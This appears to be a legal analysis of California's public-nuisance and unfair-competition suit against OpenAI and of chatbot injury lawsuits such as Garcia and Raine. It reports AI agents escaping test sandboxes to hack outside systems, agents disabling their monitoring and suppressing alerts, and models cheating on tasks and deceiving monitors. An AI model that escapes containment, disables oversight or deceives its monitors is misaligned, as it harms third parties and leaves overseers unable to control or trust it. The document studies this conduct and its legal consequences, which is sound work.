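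**Unfair.** California's courts have not settled on a test for unfairness to consumers. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, some ask whether it goes against a policy found in a specific law, and others use the federal test for unfairness.

The most relevant allegation is that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out, or removes them, during training and experiments. OpenAI has a good answer to part of this, because a test of how well a model can hack would reveal little if the model refused to try. But a developer that removes the safeguards inside a model depends more on the barriers around it. California's argument is therefore strongest if it focuses on isolation and monitoring, and shows that better versions of both were available at a reasonable cost.

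To show that OpenAI's conduct was **fraudulent**, the state has to prove that the company's statements were likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on the statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold the models.

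OpenAI may object that these statements describe its research, not the product customers buy. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) weakens that objection. In that case, the California Supreme Court allowed a suit under the Unfair Competition Law over Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The conditions did not affect the shoes, but Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The parties settled in 2003, before any court decided whether Nike had misled anyone.

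### Does the case rely on SB 53?

The first page of California's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities end a public nuisance. The state seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalties, not the larger ones in SB 53. Lawyers had expected Bonta to enforce California's new AI laws, and Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for that work.

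California could still borrow SB 53 under the unlawful ground, and the first page would not necessarily list it. News coverage of the suit mentions no such argument and gives no reason for leaving SB 53 out. However, the emergency office said in August that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* similarly concludes that state laws may be ill-equipped for such events.

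The reporting threshold would not prevent every claim under SB 53, however. A large developer must follow its published safety framework whether or not a breach leads to a serious incident, and the alleged lack of monitoring looks like a breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But by July OpenAI had named a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as the one that satisfies SB 53, so the state would have to show that the monitoring rules in the Preparedness Framework were also binding. OpenAI's statement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach would help the state's case.

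OpenAI could argue in its defence that the legislature already decided which AI incidents deserve penalties when it passed SB 53. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), another statute protects a company from an unfair-competition claim only if that statute clearly permits the conduct or bars the suit. SB 53 does not permit a developer's agents to break into other companies' systems, and it leaves other state laws in place.

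### What counts as a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is harmful to health or interferes with people's use of their property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, which means weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the defendant's conduct. It must also show that this conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

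The authorities can sometimes act against a public nuisance before anyone gets hurt. Storing explosives in the middle of a city is a textbook example, and a court can order the owner to move them before they go off. California wants the court to see OpenAI's test environment in a similar way.

The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger or pay for its removal. Such an order could require OpenAI to isolate its test networks, have staff watch the agents while they run, or let outsiders inspect the controls before certain tests. Abatement deals with the danger that remains, so it would not compensate Hugging Face for the July attack.

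### Lead paint and opioids

Two cases about ordinary products show how far courts have been willing to extend public nuisance. In California, cities and counties sued companies that had sold lead paint decades earlier. After a trial in 2013, a judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. An appeals court upheld their liability in 2017 because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The court limited the fund to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

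Oklahoma sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers and won $465 million at trial. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in November 2021. It held that selling a lawful product did not interfere with a right shared by the public, and that the company had no control over the pills after selling them. The court also worried that manufacturers would face unlimited liability. The ruling does not bind California's courts, and trial courts there must follow the lead-paint decision.

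A claim based on risky testing avoids some of the problems that defeated Oklahoma's opioid suit. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone. It chose the task, ran the agents and owned the test environment, so it cannot argue that the danger arose after the models left its control. The chain of causation is also shorter than in the opioid case, where doctors and patients made decisions that came between the drug company's marketing and the harm.

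In other ways the lead-paint case was easier for the government. The paint was on the walls of identifiable homes and remained dangerous until someone removed it, whereas a test ends and the next one may use a different model and different controls. The lead-paint court required proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard. Bonta's statement that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" fits that standard. The allegation that it ignored or missed warning signs fits only in part, because a company that missed a sign may just have been careless. California could argue that the stricter standard applies only to cases about promoting a product, and that carelessness is enough when a company creates the danger through its own operations.

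The hardest thing for California to prove is that the attack affected a public right, because a break-in at one company is usually a private wrong. California argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer or an internet connection. That group does amount to the public, but by the same reasoning almost any serious security failure at a technology company could be a public nuisance. The Oklahoma court refused to allow that kind of expansion.

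### Four disputes that could decide the case

The table lists the main points California has to prove in its two claims. The last column gives the best answers available to OpenAI, which has not yet set out its full defence in court.

| What California must show | Evidence or allegations | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | OpenAI promised constant oversight, yet learned of the attack from its victim | The company did isolate and monitor its tests, and a safeguard that fails still existed |
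| Foreseeability | OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and its agents had already escaped | Nobody could have predicted an attack through a software flaw that nobody knew about |
| Unreasonable interference | The agents also reached code databases and government health records | Most incidents did little harm, and testing helps developers find dangers before release |
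| Continuing danger | OpenAI lost control more than 80 times and has since reported agents disabling their monitoring | The company has strengthened its safeguards since July |

California has the best chance of proving that OpenAI's statements were misleading where an outsider can check them. "Robust" monitoring could mean almost anything, but the state can use logs to check whether oversight was "constant". The state's argument that OpenAI wasn't candid about its models is less convincing. Boone quotes an accusation that the company developed models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors. But OpenAI itself published some of the evidence of this behaviour, which makes it harder to argue that the company hid the problem.

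OpenAI acknowledged more incidents to the state than it made public. In California, a company's silence is generally deceptive only if it contradicts something the company has said or if the company had a duty to disclose. The state therefore needs a statement that misled people about how often OpenAI lost control.

OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to find weaknesses, which weakens any defence that the flaw was previously unknown. It probably could not have known which weakness they would find, but the complaint describes the models as able to discover novel vulnerabilities, and a developer that knows this has reason to expect them to find one in the sandbox. The earlier escapes would strengthen this argument if OpenAI's staff knew about them before July. If staff found them only when they searched old records after the attack, the escapes would be evidence of poor monitoring rather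 than knowledge.

California's evidence of public harm is uneven. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, the state fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions, but those are possible future harms. The attacks on code databases are better evidence because many applications depend on that code, so tampering with it could affect people who have no connection to OpenAI.

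OpenAI can also point to the public benefits of its research, and California concedes in its complaint that AI has the potential to guard against cyberattacks. But the state does not have to show that the research was worthless. It can ask what the public gained from running the same tests with worse containment instead of better.

California must prove a continuing danger to get abatement or an injunction, but not to get civil penalties, which punish past violations. If OpenAI's new safeguards work, a judge may find little left to order. In response, Bonta can cite OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its report a month later that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. He also argues that nobody outside OpenAI can judge the remaining risk because the company has not given his office full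 details of the incidents, an accusation OpenAI rejects.

This part of the case is harder for both sides because a trial could be years away, and by then OpenAI will be testing different models in different environments. An order designed around the July sandbox might be useless by that point, while a more general order to test models "safely" would be too vague to enforce.

### Is OpenAI being singled out?

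Boone reported that Pusateri responded to the suit by saying California seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory has found. The claim about other laboratories has some support. The BBC noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their own models. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

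The reply is a weak legal defence. An attorney general can sue one company first, as the police can stop one speeding driver, unless the reason for the choice is itself illegal. The reply could also be evidence for either side. If other developers used similar controls, OpenAI's precautions look less unreasonable. But if every major laboratory knew that agents escape, OpenAI can hardly say that it had no warning.

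The attack on Hugging Face also drew more official attention to OpenAI than to its competitors. Fifteen states demanded transparency from the company afterwards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and other laboratories as well as OpenAI, which is the wider approach OpenAI says it wants.

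The reply makes more sense as an argument about policy. A court order would bind only OpenAI, which would bear the cost and delay while its competitors remained free to test as before. The public would still face the same danger from those competitors. A statute or regulation could cover all the laboratories at once, but waiting for one would leave everyone's testing without a rule in the meantime.

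### Duties before a product exists

At the press conference announcing the suit, Bonta compared AI to cars and toys and said, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". By including testing, he goes further than most of the law that applies to AI companies, which matters here because the models that attacked Hugging Face were not for sale. Consumer and product-safety rules usually protect people who buy or use a product, and the EU's AI Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

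California is asking a court to recognise a duty that begins while a company is still training and testing a model. Florida's public nuisance claim concerns ChatGPT, a product that millions of people already use, and The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* called even that approach unusual.

The scope of such a duty will depend on which claim succeeds. If California wins only on the fraudulent ground, developers will have to describe their testing accurately, and a cautious developer could respond by disclosing less about it. A win on the unfair ground or on public nuisance would matter more, because it would require adequate containment even from developers that had made no statements about safety. California's district attorneys and some city attorneys can bring both kinds of claim, so they could enforce the duty as well as Bonta's office.

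Other attorneys general would probably copy a successful argument, and even a settlement could set a practical standard for other developers' test environments.

The case has hardly begun. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which mentions no new filing. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first response was not due before mid-December. OpenAI may file a demurrer, California's form of a request to dismiss a claim on legal grounds alone. The public nuisance claim is the most likely target because its main weakness is legal, and a judge can consider that weakness before either side has produced evidence.

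## What do injury lawsuits establish about reasonable care?

Injury lawsuits suggest that a chatbot's maker owes its users reasonable care, but no reported verdict has yet defined what that care involves. The main ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The companies she sued settled before trial. OpenAI now faces a growing number of similar suits. These suits can be brought only after someone has been injured, unlike California's attempt to stop dangerous testing.

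### Negligence and defective products

A plaintiff who claims negligence has to prove four things:

- The defendant had a duty to take reasonable care. California presumes that people owe this duty to anyone they might foreseeably injure, though courts make exceptions.
- The defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, for example by releasing a chatbot without testing how it answers suicidal users.
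- The breach caused the harm. A company is not liable for a death that would have happened anyway.
- The plaintiff suffered damage that the law recognises, such as a physical injury or the death of a close relative.

Judge Learned Hand gave a test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a better crisis safeguard costs $5 million a year and removes a 50 percent yearly chance of a death that a jury would value at $20 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so leaving the safeguard out is careless. Juries rarely do this calculation, but lawyers argue over the same quantities. For a chatbot, B also includes lost benefits, because a crude filter could cut off people whom talking helps.

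Strict product liability can make a company liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective in California if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule helps people suing AI companies because the companies hold most of the test results. A plaintiff can also claim that the company failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about.

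These tests are hard to apply to chatbots because a chatbot's replies vary with the user and the conversation, whereas a faulty brake fails in much the same way for every driver. Plaintiffs therefore look for features that influence all conversations. The petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) challenges ChatGPT's memory of intimate details, its human mannerisms, its tendency to agree with users and its habit of prolonging conversations.

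A plaintiff usually also wants to show that a safer design existed. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a suit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, in which his parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model. An upgrade helps the plaintiff because a jury can compare the new version with the older one. But OpenAI can answer that a version safer for one user may have been worse for others.

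### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, at 14, and became attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that some of the conversations were sexual, that he grew withdrawn and that his schoolwork suffered. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told a character that he could "come home" to her. The character urged him to come home, and he died by suicide moments later.

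Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Her order does not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

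Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Judge Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Design and ideas are hard to separate in practice, because the harm came through words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

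In her negligence claim, Garcia first argued that the company had a duty because it controlled the app. Conway found no authority for that argument, because earlier cases of this kind involved physical custody, such as a hospital's control over a patient. She accepted a broader argument based on Florida law, which imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. She held that the defendants created such a risk and could control it when they released the app to the public. Other plaintiffs can use this reasoning against almost any widely available chatbot if they can show that the developer knew or should have known of the risk.

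The claims against Google also survived. Goldman explains in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the technology began at Google, moved to Character AI with its founders, and partly returned when Google licensed it and rehired them. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped distribute it. Google said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed the app, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit* (2025). If other courts follow Conway's approach, a company that supplies a model or customised computing could be liable for another company's chatbot.

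### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as to speak. The company argued in its motion, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, that courts have long dismissed claims over media that allegedly led a child to suicide or homicide. Strong precedent supports this argument. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for instance, a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide.

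Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system determines what to remove from a website. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, so the company could raise the defence again with more evidence.

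FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The critics have a point. People read chatbots' answers for information and ideas, as they read books, and a government ban on political answers would plainly raise a free-speech problem. But a case like Garcia's would not necessarily fail if the output counted as speech. A requirement to check a user's age, for example, does not limit which ideas the chatbot may express to adults.

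### What the settlement left undecided

Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. According to ABC 17 News, they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the filings did not disclose the terms, which still needed judges' approval.

The settlement left the central facts undecided, including whether the design was defective and whether it caused Sewell's death. It also ended the chance of an appeal in his case. A defendant in federal court normally cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a suit, so no higher court reviewed Conway's views on speech or product liability, and other judges don't have to follow them. Other developers cannot compare the settlement amount with the cost of better safeguards because it is secret.

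### How safety documents become evidence

A company's own research and policies can help a plaintiff prove that it knew of a risk. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that its employees had warned that users might attribute too much meaning to a chatbot's words. Judge Conway held that these internal reports, if the allegations were true, could show that Google actually knew the product was defective. OpenAI gave a similar warning in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which discussed users becoming emotionally reliant on the model.

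The documents can also show which precautions were feasible. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that the company had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have intervened. It could still argue that blocking a distressed person does more harm than refusing to reproduce a song.

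California does not let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to safeguards that a company added after an injury, because companies might otherwise delay adding them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this rule does not apply to strict product liability. If a plaintiff brings both claims, a jury might therefore be allowed to consider a new parental control when deciding strict liability but have to ignore it when deciding negligence.

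The third use of a safety document is the most ambitious because it turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. Under the negligent undertaking doctrine, someone who takes on the task of protecting another person must do it with reasonable care. They can be liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if someone relies on them and suffers harm as a result. Suppose a developer offers to alert parents when a teenager appears suicidal. A mother links her account and stops checking her son's phone, but the company has left the alerts switched off. If her son is harmed as a result, her reliance on the alerts gives her a much stronger claim than she would have if the company had only said that it cares about teenagers.

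Most promises in frontier safety frameworks would be harder to enforce this way. A developer may promise to test whether its model can help make a biological weapon, but hardly anyone gives up other protection because of that promise. So a victim would need to show that the company took on a specific protective task and that its failure at that task made the danger worse.

### Industry custom and statutes

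Courts treat industry custom as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a developer cannot prove that it was careful merely by showing that its competitors took the same precautions. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owners liable because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a sensible precaution.

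This rule limits how much a shared pledge or an industry standard can protect AI companies. A jury could find the standard too low, especially if the companies wrote it themselves. But juries must also judge what was reasonable when the company acted, and in 2024 there was little experience of how people behave after months of conversation with a chatbot.

Breaking a statute can count more heavily against a defendant than falling behind competitors. In California, under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the harm, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm to people like the victim. The defendant can rebut the presumption.

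Four of the first eight California suits that plaintiffs asked to coordinate use this route, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. All four cite the state's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites the manslaughter statute. Proving deliberateness is an obstacle because the plaintiffs have to connect a chatbot's words to the intent of people at OpenAI. In *Garcia*, Conway let a similar claim proceed under a Florida law on sexual conduct with minors online, but mainly because neither side had properly argued whether the law covered the conversations.

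California's newer laws may be easier to use in injury lawsuits. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. A breach of SB 53 would be much less useful to a family in a suicide case, because that law concerns catastrophes.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for homework, became his main confidant, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

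In October 2025 the parents added allegations about how OpenAI instructed its models to handle self-harm. They say that in 2022 the company told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss the subject. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to continue such conversations and give users a space to feel heard, without encouraging self-harm. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide from its list of prohibited topics and told the model to take care instead. Proving this sequence would help the parents argue that OpenAI had a stricter safeguard and chose to drop it. OpenAI could respond that a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected, so the change may have been an attempt at better care.

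OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that his full chat history showed the chatbot did not cause his death, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, which summarizes reports by NBC News and Bloomberg. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal. The parents' lawyers called the response disturbing, according to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*.

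**Causation.** Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is generally not liable if the person who died understood what they were doing and was able to stop. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot has even less of a duty than a counsellor. The Raines can answer that OpenAI, unlike the pastors, designed a product for hundreds of millions of people.

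The transcripts give a jury more evidence than most suicide cases do, though they cannot show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Both sides can use the figure of 100 referrals. It shows that a safeguard worked many times, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected a danger and that OpenAI had not arranged a stronger response.

OpenAI's terms prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm and require parental consent for users under 18. In California, misusing a product against its instructions does not automatically defeat a claim. The company can escape liability if the misuse was unforeseeable, and otherwise a jury can reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the blame. It is hard to call a conversation about suicide unforeseeable when the company had written rules for it. The defence looks stronger if the user worked hard to get around a safeguard, for example by pretending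 to be writing a story.

Particle News reports that OpenAI also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Congress passed the law in 1996 with websites that host users' posts in mind. ChatGPT writes its own replies, so the defence is weaker for OpenAI than for a social network. A prompt rarely dictates the words of the answer, though OpenAI could argue that users' prompts and other people's writing determine the output.

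Even social media companies have had difficulty using Section 230 as a defence when plaintiffs attack the design of a platform. Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, reports that a Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, held that Section 230 does not apply unless plaintiffs try to hold a company liable for allowing harmful content to exist. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, goes further and claims that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. *Garcia* does not support that claim, because Conway's order never discusses Section 230.

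### One proceeding for many California cases

On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. The order paused all 12 cases and barred new challenges to the complaints until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination probably meant a longer wait for the Raines, who had sued months before the others.

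In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs and warned them to cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Later coverage reports neither a ruling on whether the claims are legally valid nor a trial date. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the coordination as a move from isolated complaints to large-scale product litigation. That is true of how the courts are organising the cases, but coordination does not show whether the claims have merit.

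### The 2026 filings

The best count comes from a hearing in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that plaintiffs' lawyers put the number of suits over suicide and other harm at about two dozen and expected it to reach 50 or more. That figure includes suits from 2025, and the forecast comes from lawyers with an interest in a large proceeding. The complaints filed in 2026 cover several kinds of harm:

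- Suicide. A Canadian mother sued in June over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. In October the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleged that ChatGPT had convinced him over three months that life was suffering, as his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe.
- Delusions and psychosis. A man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports. Two of the October suits, by Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, also allege psychosis.
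- Other psychological harm. Paul Hebert, who founded a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, alleges that OpenAI ignored four notices about suicide risk, according to Tech Observer (2026).
- Medical advice. A Florida pastor says that bad advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports.
- Violence and stalking. Victims of ChatGPT users allege that it helped or encouraged the people who harmed them.

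The last group of lawsuits raises a different question about duty, because the victims may never have used ChatGPT. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says the chatbot helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

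A company's position is harder to defend once someone has told it about a particular user. In April a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who she said was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim for negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who hands a car or a gun to a person they should know is dangerous. OpenAI said it suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, the day before she sued. Her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. A judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protected her while the case continued but did not decide who was right.

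Another federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a related suit in state court did not justify dismissing or pausing the case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he found too little overlap between the two cases. His ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

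### Can these rules reach a catastrophe that has not happened?

Injury lawsuits establish what counts as reasonable care only indirectly. Damages require an injury, and negligence law gives little guidance on how much a developer should spend to prevent a disaster. Suppose an accident could do $1 trillion of damage. If its yearly probability is one in a million, the Hand formula justifies spending up to $1 million a year to eliminate the risk. If the probability is one in a thousand, the limit rises to $1 billion. Experts could disagree that widely about the probability, and a jury would have no good way to choose between their estimates.

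The threat of future liability may still encourage precautions. But *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Harvard economist and law professor Steven Shavell, argues that liability deters too little when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A developer worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, even if it causes $5 trillion in harm. Shavell's argument favours safety regulation for the largest risks, with liability as a supplement.

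In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. He also proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe too large to compensate. If an AI agent shut down one hospital and could easily have shut down a thousand, the award would reflect part of the larger danger. Developers would then have to pay for near misses before a catastrophe, provided that someone was hurt. However, the Supreme Court made the punitive damages proposal harder to carry out when it held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

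John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes strict liability for AI. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he says it reflects "epistemological arrogance", because courts cannot know the full consequences of making developers pay for harm without fault. A jury sees the person a chatbot injured but not the people it helped, so heavy damages could discourage products that do more good than harm. This is a serious objection to strict liability for a medical chatbot. It is weaker against negligence, which already takes the benefits into account, or against liability for an agent that escapes from a test, since the public would lose little from better containment.

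Courts also limit who can recover. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that businesses could not sue in negligence for income lost to a huge gas leak that had not damaged their property. An AI agent that disabled a payment network could cause thousands of shops the same kind of loss. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over social media's effects on children, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. An individual user had succeeded in June, when a judge upheld a $6 million verdict for a young woman who said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

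The chatbot cases could still influence how developers handle larger dangers. If a jury found OpenAI careless for rushing the tests of GPT-4o, or for failing to act on its own warnings, every developer would have a reason to document its testing and follow up on what it finds, which also helps prevent catastrophes. But a verdict about a teenager's conversations would not establish how securely a company should isolate an agent that can break into other people's computers.

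## How do regulators and litigants obtain internal safety evidence?

Regulators and litigants mostly have to get internal safety evidence from the company itself. Only OpenAI's logs, messages and staff can fully show who was watching its agents in July 2026, for example, and the same is true of most conduct that safety duties cover. The table lists the six main ways to get this evidence, in the order they usually come up in a case.

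| Means | Who can use it | What it reaches | How a company can resist or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The authority that a statute names | Events that meet the legal definition | Decide that an event falls below the threshold; describe it vaguely |
| Whistleblower | Employees who are willing to speak | What those people saw or heard | Limit who sees what; enforce confidentiality rules where the law allows |
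| Investigative subpoena | Attorneys general; the Federal Trade Commission | Documents, written answers and often testimony, before any lawsuit | Read requests narrowly; claim privilege; ask to narrow the demand |
| Court order to comply | The authority that issued the subpoena | Whatever the judge finds relevant | Argue that the demand is too broad; appeal |
| Discovery | Both sides in a lawsuit | Documents, data and sworn interviews | Claim privilege or trade secrets; try to get the case dismissed |
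| Testimony at trial | Both sides | Answers under oath, usually in public | Settle; ask the judge to seal exhibits |

### Incident reports

Incident reports are the easiest evidence for a regulator to obtain because the company gathers the facts. But a company can report only what it notices. KQED reported that Hugging Face had shut down the July intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

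Under California's SB 53, members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and large developers must regularly send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years. The attorney general can later demand the full text.

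The victims of an AI incident also hold evidence. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by 30 September. Its models had bypassed these organisations' security controls or otherwise affected their websites and services. Any of the organisations that kept server logs can give them to an investigator without asking OpenAI.

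### Whistleblowers under SB 53

An employee can tell an authority that a company's report was incomplete or never filed. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for hacking skill would probably qualify, but a contractor or a salesperson would not.

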